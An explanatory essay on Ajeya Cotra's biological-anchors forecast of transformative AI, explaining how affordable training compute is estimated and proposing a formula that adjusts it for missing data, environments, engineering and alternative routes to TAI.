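# From affordable compute to transformative AI: adjusting a forecast for data, engineering and other pathways

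## What a compute forecast measures and what it leaves out

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody can directly measure how far away it is, so some forecasters estimate how much computation a developer would need to train a powerful enough system, and in which year a developer could first afford it. An influential forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Her model gives the probability, for each year up to 2100, that some developer could afford the necessary computation. Readers often mistake this for the probability that TAI will exist by that year.

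Cotra made the definition of TAI concrete through economic growth. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview about the draft, she told Daniel Filan that the world economy currently doubles about every 25 years and would double every two and a half under TAI. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* expresses the same threshold as growth in gross world product of roughly 20–30% a year. The definition deliberately leaves open the form of the technology, which could be one program or thousands. But Cotra needed a particular thing to train in order to estimate what training would require, so she narrowed the question to a *transformative model*, a single trained model that would amount to TAI if many copies of it ran. She pictured a virtual worker who could do any remote job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person. She thought such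 a model would be sufficient for TAI and perhaps somewhat more than necessary.

### Why compute

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, a very large set of internal numbers, over many examples or attempts. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

One reason to forecast compute is that it has a unit. Forecasters could instead extrapolate from what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, but Cotra told Filan that people don't agree on how to measure that progress. She had heard some argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away. Others told her that AI could already handle vision, hearing, language and motor control, and that these only had to be put together. A forecaster who took all these measures seriously could hardly make a forecast. With compute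 as the measure, Cotra felt uncertain between about 10 and 80 years.

Compute also looked like the scarcest input. In a 2022 summary of the draft, the research group Epoch AI pointed out that many deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power. Compute had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, against a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. Studies of scaling had also found predictable returns to larger training runs. This is decent evidence that compute was the bottleneck in the past, but weaker evidence that it will be for a transformative model, because much of the past success came on tasks with plentiful examples, such as predicting text.

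Cotra also wanted to estimate how much compute would be enough without any new ideas. In the 1990s, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others had forecast that human-level AI would arrive once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, which put the date between 2010 and 2030. In her view, they left out the cost of finding the program such a computer should run, which is larger than the cost of the computer. Training is a brute-force way to search for that program, and most of her work went into estimating what that search would cost.

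### From a brain to a compute requirement

The *compute requirement* is the amount of compute needed to train a transformative model using a given year's algorithms. Cotra expressed it as a probability distribution, first for 2020 algorithms. She used biology as a guide because the human brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible.

The calculation starts with the brain, which has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations, the brain performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A transformative model might need to be larger than this because human artefacts tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, or smaller because it would not need every human ability. Cotra settled on ten times the brain's figure, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process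 what a person processes in one second. Such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks.

Larger models need more data, and the relation is close to a power law. That gives her formula for the training compute:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, P is its number of parameters, and K and α are constants from studies of how data needs grow with model size, with α around 0.8. The bracketed term is the number of data points. H is the *effective horizon length*, which is how long the model must act before it gets feedback that counts as one data point. For a model predicting the next word, H is about a second. For a model that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and learns only at the end whether it won, H is ten minutes. At the far extreme, H is years for natural selection, where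 the feedback is whether an animal reproduced.

H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She suspected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so the natural first guess for H is just as long. But H could be shorter, because human trainers can immediately reward behaviour that pays off later, and long tasks can break down into short ones. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, observed in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his layperson's guide to the draft, that a model that has learned to write a good next sentence may be able to write an essay. Cotra allowed for both views by dividing the possible horizons into short, medium and long bands, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year.

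In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah estimated the compute requirement by multiplying median values. He put the number of data points at about 10¹³, which gives roughly 10²⁹ FLOP for each second of horizon. Cotra's distributions centre nearer 10³⁰, and Shah thought this was probably because she combined whole distributions rather than just their medians. At 10³⁰ FLOP for each second, a nine-hour horizon requires about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is Cotra's median for the medium band.

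She added three more estimates that use biology in other ways, making six "biological anchors". She weighted each anchor by her probability that the true requirement is distributed roughly as that anchor predicts.

| Anchor | What the estimate rests on | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
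| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
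| None of these | Requirement higher than every anchor | – | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary has the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the other way round; the ones here are from Cotra's own text.

The lowest and highest anchors don't use the formula. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra started with a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this about a thousandfold, partly because existing models need far more experience than a child does. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ worm-sized nervous systems were active at any moment, together performing 10²⁵ FLOP per second, for 10¹⁶ seconds.

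In every distribution, she also gave zero probability to amounts of compute below 10²³ FLOP and discounted amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷ on a sliding scale. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars to train. She reasoned that if that much compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have built one. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability this way, and its median rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. People who expected TAI within a few years objected that this came close to ruling out their view in advance, and she conceded to Filan that it partly did.

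The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Its weights are judgements, and most of the criticism she received was about them.

### When somebody can pay

Algorithms improve, so the requirement falls over time. Meanwhile the compute that a developer can buy grows, both because hardware gets cheaper and because budgets rise. The *affordability probability* is the chance that the two have met:

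Affordability probability in year Y = P(requirement in year Y ≤ compute affordable in year Y)

The compute required in year Y is the 2020 requirement reduced by algorithmic progress since then. The compute affordable in year Y is the money available for one training run multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. Multiplying the affordable compute by the algorithmic gain, instead of reducing the requirement, gives the same answer. Training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year is called *effective compute*. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on the same model, explains that effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency.

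Cotra spent far less effort on these three inputs than on the anchors. According to the Alignment Newsletter, she assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a total gain of one to five orders of magnitude depending on the anchor. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years and level off at about a millionth of its 2020 value. Spending on the largest single run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The spending figure covers only the final run, not the earlier experiments or the researchers' salaries. She also assumed that the people paying would believe they had "a good shot" at something extraordinary, as she put it to Filan. A run is therefore "affordable" in this forecast if some developer both could and would pay for it.

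The affordability probability for a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the amount of compute affordable that year. A rough calculation for 2050 starts from 2020, when a dollar bought at best about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Twelve halvings of the price raise that to 4 × 10²⁰, so a trillion-dollar run, near Cotra's spending ceiling, would perform 4 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithms also halve the requirement every three years, effective compute is a thousand times higher, at 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is above the medians of the first four anchors in the table, which carry 65% of the weight. The full model gives a probability below 65%, because part of those distributions lies above 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP and Cotra's growth curves flatten as they near their ceilings.

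In Epoch AI's tabulation, her best-guess inputs give a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 that the compute needed for transformative AI will be affordable. The probability reaches 50% in 2052. The 2100 figure depends a good deal on the last row of the table, the chance that no anchor suffices. In the version she described to Filan, that chance shrinks from 10% to 3% over the century; if she held it at 10%, the curve would end at about 70%. Some of the price, spending and efficiency assumptions have held up poorly since 2020.

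### Affordable and developed

These forecasts of when enough compute will be affordable are reported as forecasts of transformative AI (TAI) itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a widely read blog essay on the draft, presents them as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Epoch AI's table is headed "P(TAI before 2030)", although its text explains the proxy. Epoch AI's later *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the same four components (investment, hardware price, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement), and its output is also labelled as the probability of TAI being trained in each year.

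A 2022 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs prediction tournaments, suggests how far the probability of affordable compute can be from the probability of TAI. The institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Rose Hadshar reported in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that, with their answers as inputs, Cotra's model gives a probability of about 35% that the compute for TAI will be affordable by 2070. When asked directly about TAI by 2070, defined as a year of more than 15% world growth, the median superforecaster answered 3.75%. The superforecasters would probably also have rejected Cotra's distribution for how much compute TAI requires, so the ninefold gap can't be attributed entirely to what affordability leaves out. But it does show that people can supply the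 inputs to a compute forecast and still think TAI is much less likely than the forecast's output would suggest.

**Affordable compute is not sufficient.** When Cotra asks whether a given amount of compute would be enough, she assumes that researchers have a few years to work out the training method and that they have "access to the requisite data and environments". A *training environment* is a simulated or real setting in which a model acts and learns from scored results. For next-word prediction, much of the raw material already exists as text. For long-horizon training, however, Cotra sketches a population of AI agents competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes that last several subjective years. People could supply only a tiny share of the feedback, because running the model at human speed would take far too long. Someone would have to build those worlds in addition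 to buying the compute. Karnofsky thought it might be prohibitively difficult to set up training so that a model gets a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter.

The forecast also leaves out calendar time. Filan gave the example of a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on a machine that performs 10²⁰ a second, which would take around 100,000 days. Cotra answered that developers can process most data points in parallel. For example, they might process 100 million data points in 1,000 successive steps of 100,000 each. She thought this would probably hold for the anchors that require less compute and was unsure about those that require the most, where each attempt takes a long time. The forecast also omits ordinary engineering problems, such as making a system reliable enough to use, and the possibility that regulation or a catastrophe halts research. The *readiness probability* is the chance that data,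 environments and engineering are also in place by a given year, given that the compute is affordable.

The world could reach tenfold growth without anyone training a single transformative model. Cotra gave Filan the example of a collection of specialised models, joined with some conventional programming, that together transform the economy before any one model could do so alone. Karnofsky thought something like this was perhaps the most likely way for TAI to arrive sooner than forecast. As AI spreads through the economy, firms would adapt different systems to different jobs, and eventually somebody might combine them to automate science without one extremely expensive training run. The *other-pathway probability* is the chance that TAI has arrived by a given year by another route, given that the single-large-model route has not produced it.

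Some routes to TAI that need less compute than expected belong in the compute requirement rather than the other-pathway probability. One is a more efficient way of training a single big model. Cotra interpreted her anchors broadly enough to include this, so an anchor counts as correct if any training run within its compute range produces TAI, whatever the method. Another is a lopsided model, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, which the Alignment Newsletter lists among the reasons TAI might come early. If one such model would be transformative, a forecaster should lower the compute requirement to account for it. Raising the other-pathway probability as well would count the same model twice.

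## How Cotra made the conversion in 2020

Cotra moved from affordable compute to TAI in the fourth and last part of her draft, *Timelines estimates and responses to objections*. She listed reasons why TAI might come later than the compute forecast suggests and reasons why it might come sooner. Without using a formula, she judged that they roughly cancel around the middle of the century and rounded her median from 2052 to 2050.

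Holden Karnofsky quotes the main passages in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a response to a critical essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to arrive much sooner. In one passage, Cotra warns that her model does not directly estimate the probability of TAI and that it assumes algorithms, prices and spending follow "business-as-usual" trends.

### Reasons for a later date

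A developer needs data, training environments and human feedback as well as compute. Cotra expected that these would not hold developers up, though she was far from certain. Her assumptions about spending give that view some support. She assumed that acquiring data costs little compared with the computation used on it, and she allowed for projects that cost much more than their final training run. Hadshar reports that she thought total spending might be two to ten times the cost of the final run. A developer who spent $100 billion on that run in 2040 would therefore have spent at least another $100 billion on staff, earlier experiments and everything else. The forecast thus includes money for the other inputs, but no extra time for producing them.

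Problems also tend to appear once somebody makes a path to TAI concrete. The model may be unreliable or break down in unfamiliar situations. It may need many different kinds of data, or the scaling laws that set the compute requirement may fail at larger sizes. The draft contains an example of a requirement that somebody looking only at total FLOP would miss. Cotra thought that a model working at human speed would run its whole network between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. She added in a footnote that a model with a long horizon would probably have to run thousands of times a second during training, because otherwise training would take too long.

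Finally, regulation, a global catastrophe or an "AI winter" (a period in which funders and researchers lose interest) could stall AI research. Cotra listed this possibility but did not try to model outside events that halt research. This is a large omission because a ban or a catastrophe could delay TAI by any amount, while having to build a missing dataset might delay it by a few years.

### Reasons for an earlier date

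Cotra's most general reason for expecting TAI sooner is that her model follows only one route, which she called the "big model path". By the time a developer can afford that path, somebody may have already reached TAI by it or a cheaper one. Her argument covers both a gradual economic transition driven by many technologies and a single program built on methods that don't descend from today's machine learning. If the big model path is possible and she correctly estimated when it becomes attainable, counting the other routes can only raise the probability of TAI, so her figures would be underestimates at every date.

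The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on both conditions. A path is attainable only if the developer has the data and the engineering as well as the compute, and Cotra's model covers only the compute. Yudkowsky questioned the other condition, that the path would produce TAI. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. In that case the cost of the big model path would not help predict when TAI arrives. Karnofsky replied that something not too different from the GPT architecture was a strong contender. The evidence since then favours Karnofsky on this point. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra's draft with having been right about scaling.

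TAI might also come sooner because a model with uneven abilities would probably be cheaper to build than one with a person's balance of abilities. But Cotra had already allowed for some of this in her estimate of the model's size. She told Filan that she might take off an order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does. Raising her curve for uneven abilities would therefore count part of their effect twice.

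The last reason is that she put ceilings on her trends, whereas in reality progress is more likely to slow down than to stop. This mostly affects the later decades, where she trusted her numbers least. According to Hadshar, she considered her hardware forecast plausible until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" after that, since new technologies such as optical computing might lower prices further. This reason corrects the affordability forecast itself, not the step from affordability to TAI, and anyone who disagrees with the ceilings can change them in her spreadsheet.

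### Too high early, too low late

The balance between these reasons shifts over time. Cotra expected her model to overestimate the probability of TAI in the very near term, and gave 2025 as an example. Even if somebody could pay for the compute by then, a few years would be too short to assemble datasets, test for robustness and comply with regulations. Researchers would also have had little time to find a cheaper route. By 2075 they would have had half a century for all of this, and she thought it especially likely that they would have found an entirely different path. She therefore treated the model's distant probabilities as too low. She guessed that the two errors cancel at about the median.

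The direction of this pattern is well argued, but its turning point is a guess. Both sets of reasons depend on how many years researchers have had, not on when the probability of affordable compute reaches 50%. If the compute forecast had a median of 2040 instead of 2050, researchers would have had ten fewer years to build environments or discover other routes by then, so the reasons for delay should count for more at the median. A forecaster who changes Cotra's compute inputs therefore can't assume that the two sides still cancel there.

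### The figures before and after

| | Raw: compute is affordable | Adjusted: TAI exists | Range Cotra found plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 18% | 15% | 2% to 45% |
| Median year | 2052 | 2050 | 2040 to 2090 |
| By 2100 | 78% | 80% | 60% to 90% |

Published accounts differ on the first row. Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, list 18% as Cotra's "best guess" for the probability of TAI by 2036. But when Cotra looked back on the draft in 2022, she used 15% as her original probability.

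Of the two figures for 2036, 18% fits the raw affordability curve and 15% is the adjusted one. Cotra's spreadsheet gives 9.1% for 2031 and 10.6% for 2032, a rise of 1.5 percentage points. At that pace the curve would reach 16.6% in 2036, which is already above 15%. But the curve has to rise faster than that to reach 46% by 2050. The average rise needed from 2032 onward is almost two points a year, which would put 2036 at 18.5%. The lower figure also fits Cotra's view that the near-term output was too high. In a discussion of the draft, she said that the probability of TAI would reach 10% somewhere between 2031 and 2036, and the raw curve reaches it in 2031 or 2032, at the early end of that range.

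The confusion probably comes from the phrase "best guess". Cotra published three versions of her compute forecast, called best guess, conservative and aggressive. The best-guess version uses her preferred inputs to estimate the probability that compute is affordable. Grilo and Holm list that version's 18% for 2036 in the same table column as her adjusted median of 2050, under a heading about TAI.

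The difference between 15% and 18% hardly mattered for Cotra's purposes. She told Filan that she looked at 2036 because Karnofsky had written in 2016 that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Both figures are above 10%. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a plausible case for a probability in the tens of percent over the next 10 to 20 years. If there was, it would put more money into risks from AI and could base its grants on more specific guesses about who would build TAI and how.

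### How large the adjustments are

Cotra's adjustments are small compared with the reasons she gave for them. Missing inputs other than compute lower the probability of TAI, while other routes to TAI raise it, so each effect may be much larger than the net change, but her figures don't show how large. If nobody could reach TAI by another route before 2036, lowering 18% to 15% would imply a one-in-six chance that something other than compute is still missing when the compute is affordable. For 2100, the raw curve leaves a 22% chance that no developer can afford the compute. If everything else were certain to be ready by then, raising 78% to 80% would imply that another route delivers TAI in only one in eleven of those cases, which is surprisingly low for someone who thought an entirely different path especially likely by 2075.

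Cotra had also made some of the adjustment before the conversion. She lowered the early probabilities by discounting small amounts of compute. She raised the late ones by letting the chance that no anchor suffices shrink from 10% to 3% over the century. If that chance had stayed at 10%, the raw curve would end at about 72% instead of 78%. This assumption therefore adds about 6 percentage points to the figure for 2100, about three times as much as the explicit adjustment from 78% to 80%.

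The ranges in the table are much wider than any of these changes. Grilo and Holm quote Cotra as saying that anything from about 2% to about 45% could be defensible for 2036. She could also imagine arriving at a probability between 60% and 90% for TAI this century, though she called this even more tentative than her view of the median. She varied the model's inputs to find the earliest and latest medians she considered plausible, which were 2040 and 2090, ten years before and 40 years after her own median. An earlier draft gave 2080 as the latest.

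In the 2021 interview, Cotra told Filan that she thought the error from the conversion was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty inside the model. She pointed out that the model's estimate of the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

This can be checked by using her own growth assumptions to convert delays into compute. Together, her trends in prices, algorithms and spending multiply effective compute by ten roughly every two and a half years, or about every four years once spending reaches its ceiling. A ten-year wait for training environments would therefore delay TAI by as much as underestimating the compute requirement by two and a half to four orders of magnitude. That is serious but small next to 22 orders of magnitude, so her answer holds up for delays of this kind. It is harder to defend for a stall in research, which has no obvious maximum length.

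### A central estimate or an upper bound

The argument about cheaper routes implies that the raw probabilities are too low. Cotra did not accept this outright, because she saw other distortions in the model, many of which raised its probabilities. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were fairly confident that the probabilities were at the low end. They gave more weight than she did to the anchors that need little compute, and they found the argument about cheaper routes more convincing. She settled on treating the model's output as a "rough central estimate" of when TAI will be developed. Karnofsky's reply quotes her admission that she got there by mentally combining "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations", which a fully principled and transparent analysis would handle separately.

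The list of reasons for a later date omits one of these considerations. Karnofsky explains that Cotra also lowered her probabilities to meet a general burden of proof, because a claim as surprising as TAI within a few decades needs strong evidence. This reason can't be checked the way a missing dataset can. It also overlaps with the other reasons, since a forecaster may find TAI surprising because it requires so much besides compute.

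Karnofsky's own forecast shows how much this kind of caution can change a date. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on when TAI will arrive. In Karnofsky's view, affordable compute provides a soft upper bound, because TAI should probably exist once developers can pay for the brute-force method and have had decades to produce new ideas and environments. That argument alone puts the median for TAI no later than 2052, the median for affordable compute. Yet in his reply to Yudkowsky he gave his own median as around 2060, and said that he was more inclined than Cotra to adjust in the conservative direction. He also knew several people who had read the same report and arrived at medians of 15 years or less. Some of them may have weighted the anchors differently, so the conversion may not explain the whole spread.

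Cotra recalled in 2022 that her probabilities had moved around a good deal while she was working on the draft, and that she would have given meaningfully different answers on another day or if somebody had framed the question differently. An adjustment of two or three percentage points is well within that variation.

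## Set up the calculation

Cotra weighed in her head the reasons for a later date against those for an earlier one, and published only the net result. A formula lets a forecaster change one reason at a time and see how much the answer changes. The formula below is a reconstruction, and Cotra may not have thought about the step this way.

The calculation combines three probabilities for the same year Y. The first is the affordability probability, F. The second is the readiness probability, d, which is conditional on the compute being affordable. The third is the other-pathway probability, o, which is conditional on the big-model route not having produced TAI.

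P(TAI by Y) = F·d + (1 − F·d)·o

The big-model route produces TAI by year Y if the compute is affordable and everything else is ready, which has probability F·d. Otherwise, with probability 1 − F·d, TAI exists by then only if another route has produced it, which has probability o. The total probability of TAI by year Y is therefore F·d + (1 − F·d)·o.

Suppose F is 50%, d is 88% and o is 11%. Out of 100 possible futures, the compute is affordable in 50, and in 44 of those everything else is ready too, so a big model leads to TAI. Another route leads to TAI in 11% of the other 56 futures, or about six, which brings the total with TAI back to about 50.

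The right value of d depends on what is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between having a technical capability, deploying it and transforming society with it. In an expert survey cited in the review, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, but the median for full automation of labour is 2116. Not all of that gap is deployment time, because the wording of a question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. TAI is defined by its effect on the world, so d has to cover deployment. A forecaster who only wants to know when a transformative model will exist can leave deployment out and use a higher d.

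### When the adjustments cancel

Missing inputs take F(1 − d) away from the affordability probability, and other routes add (1 − F·d)·o. The total equals F when these two amounts are the same, which happens at

o = F(1 − d) / (1 − F·d)

TAI is more likely than affordable compute if o is above this break-even value, and less likely if o is below it. The table applies the formula to three years, taking F from Cotra's raw curve. The values of d and o are illustrative, not Cotra's estimates, but they reproduce her adjusted figures of roughly 15%, 50% and 80%.

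| Year | F | d | F·d | o | P(TAI) | Break-even o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 18% | 70% | 12.6% | 3% | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| 2052 | 50% | 88% | 44.0% | 11% | 50.2% | 10.7% |
| 2100 | 78% | 96% | 74.9% | 20% | 79.9% | 12.4% |

In 2036, other routes add only about half of what missing inputs take away. In 2052 the two amounts are almost equal, and in 2100 other routes add more. Cotra described this pattern, in which the raw curve is too high early and too low late.

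Many other inputs would fit her figures equally well, so d and o each need evidence of their own. For example, a d of 50% and an o of 6.6% also give 15% for 2036, and a d of 90% and an o of 33% also give 80% for 2100.

The break-even value rises steeply with F. If d is 80%, other routes need only a 2% probability of success to make up for the missing inputs when F is 10%, but they need 17% when F is 50% and 64% when F is 90%. This is because other routes add to the total only in futures where the big-model route has failed, and those become rarer as F rises. So if Cotra was right that her late probabilities are too low, either d has to be close to 100% by then or the other routes have to be very likely to succeed.

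The effect of an error also depends on which input is wrong. For 2036, raising d by 10 percentage points adds less than 2 points to the probability of TAI, while raising o by 10 points adds almost 9. For 2100, the same increases add about 6 points for d and 2.5 for o. A near-term forecast built on a low F is therefore much more sensitive to opinions about cheaper routes than about datasets. In all three years, an error in F changes the result by roughly 70% to 80% of the error's size.

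These sensitivities change if the compute forecast does. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. Suppose a forecaster accepts this and sets F at 50% for 2036, but keeps d at 70% and o at 3% because researchers have had no more time than before. The probability of TAI by 2036 is then 37%, 13 points below F. For the probability to equal F, o would have to be 23%.

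### The same calculation in dates

It is sometimes easier to think about when each input will arrive than about the chance that it has arrived by a fixed year. The big-model route can't finish until its last input is there, and TAI comes by whichever route finishes first:

Date of TAI = the earlier of (the latest of: compute, data, environments, engineering) and (other routes)

Suppose the necessary datasets exist in 2040, the compute is affordable in 2045, developers finish the engineering in 2047 and the training environments are ready in 2049. The big-model route then produces TAI in 2049. Cheaper chips that make the compute affordable in 2041 don't change that date, because the environments still aren't ready until 2049. Another route that succeeds in 2060 doesn't change it either, but one that succeeds in 2043 brings TAI forward by six years.

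A forecaster would give each input's date a probability distribution, have a computer draw a full set of dates thousands of times, and count the share of draws in which TAI comes by year Y. This agrees with the formula if F is the share of draws in which the compute is affordable by Y, d is the share of those in which the other inputs have also arrived, and o is the share of the remaining draws in which another route has worked. Drawing dates also keeps the probability of TAI from falling over time, an easy mistake to make when picking d and o separately for each year.

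The dates depend on when developers can start work on the other inputs, which the probabilities don't show. If developers work on data and environments for years before they can afford the final training run, these inputs may cause no delay. But some problems may only show up when someone tests a model of nearly the right size. In that case, developers couldn't start solving them until the compute was affordable, or shortly before, and the big-model route would always finish some years later.

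### Delay and permanent failure

If everything else always takes L years longer than the compute, the probability that the big-model route has succeeded by year Y equals the probability that the compute was affordable by year Y − L. The delay therefore lowers the probability for year Y by L times the affordability curve's rise per year.

The affordability curve that Epoch AI tabulated from Cotra's model rises by 39 points between 2030 and 2050, to 47%, or 1.95 points a year. Between 2050 and 2100 it rises by 31 points, or 0.62 points a year. A three-year delay therefore lowers the early part of the curve by about 6 points and the late part by about 2. These estimates use average slopes, but the curve still rises by more than a point a year just after 2050 and flattens later, so the reduction by 2100 would be somewhat less than 2 points.

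The early part of the curve is fairly straight, so only the average delay matters there. An even chance of no delay or a six-year delay lowers the forecast by the same 6 points as a certain three-year delay.

A constant delay also explains why d should rise over time. With a three-year delay, d for a given year is the probability that compute was affordable three years earlier divided by the probability that it is affordable that year. On Cotra's curve, d is about 69% in 2036, 90% in 2052 and 98% in 2100, close to the illustrative values in the table. It rises even if developers never close the gap any faster, because in most futures where compute is affordable by a late date, it has been affordable for a long time.

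Permanent failure, whether from a lasting ban, a catastrophe that ends AI research, or a missing input that nobody ever produces, would stop the big-model route at every later date. On its own, a 10% chance of this lowers the forecast by 4.7 points in 2050 and 7.8 points in 2100. This reduction grows with F, whereas the effect of a delay shrinks at later dates.

A forecaster can combine the two by multiplying the delayed curve by the chance that no permanent failure occurs. A three-year delay and a 10% chance of permanent failure give a d of about 88% for 2100, instead of the 96% in the table. If o stays at 20%, the probability of TAI by 2100 falls from 80% to 75%. With a three-year delay, the table's 96% implies only about a 2% chance of permanent failure, which is too low for anyone who thinks a lasting ban is a serious possibility.

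### When steps succeed or fail together

The readiness probability covers several inputs, and the obvious way to estimate it is to give each input a probability and multiply. That is correct under one condition. Each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded:

d = P(data) × P(environments, given data) × P(engineering, given data and environments)

All three terms also assume that the compute is affordable. If a forecaster instead estimates each step separately and multiplies the results, the product is right only when the steps are independent.

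If five steps each have an 80% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 80%. That is the maximum, because several conditions together are at most as likely as the least likely of them, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains. In principle, the chance could be zero, if a different step failed in each fifth of the possible futures.

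Inputs to AI are probably partly dependent on one another, because they share causes such as investment. Suppose there is a 75% chance that money for AI stays plentiful. If it does, each of the five steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is 58%. A forecaster who worked through the steps in order should use 80% for the first, then 88%, 92%, 94% and 95%, because each success is evidence that money is still plentiful.

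The other-pathway probability, o, also depends on whether the routes are independent. If five independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 23%. If all five depend on the same breakthrough, it could be as low as 5%. Treating a long list of routes as independent can therefore make o too high, just as treating a long list of obstacles as independent can make d too low.

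The two sides of the formula also depend on each other, because o applies only where the big-model route has failed, and a ban or a catastrophe that stopped that route would probably stop others too. In the example for 2052, the big-model route has failed in 56 of 100 futures. Suppose that in 10 of these something has halted AI research altogether. If other routes have a 13% chance in the remaining 46, o is about 11%. But if the big model has failed only because chips are expensive, researchers have a strong reason to look for a cheaper method, and o should be higher.

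### A forecast of less than 1%

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce a very low result. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Sanders and Allyn-Feuer, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, multiplies the probabilities of ten steps. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. That includes physical work, so it is a more demanding standard than Cotra's virtual worker.

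| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
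| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Many readers objected that this was an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". The name comes from Yudkowsky's 2016 post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, about the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

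Yudkowsky identified three errors behind such results. First, people multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages succeeded, or they make that assumption but don't adjust the later probabilities enough, because an imagined surprise is less persuasive than a real one. Second, they overlook possible ways around a stage. Third, they tend to choose middling probabilities, so multiplying enough stages makes anything look unlikely.

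Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics works was Yudkowsky's other example, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate in stages how many potential customers will buy, which works much better than guessing the final rate directly. Working in stages also helps people avoid the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a project will take. He argued that two examples of failure were too few to show that the method usually does harm. That seems right, and nobody can yet check the outcome in one of those examples. But TAI forecasters have no past cases to correct their estimates against, as a sales team does with thousands of past customers.

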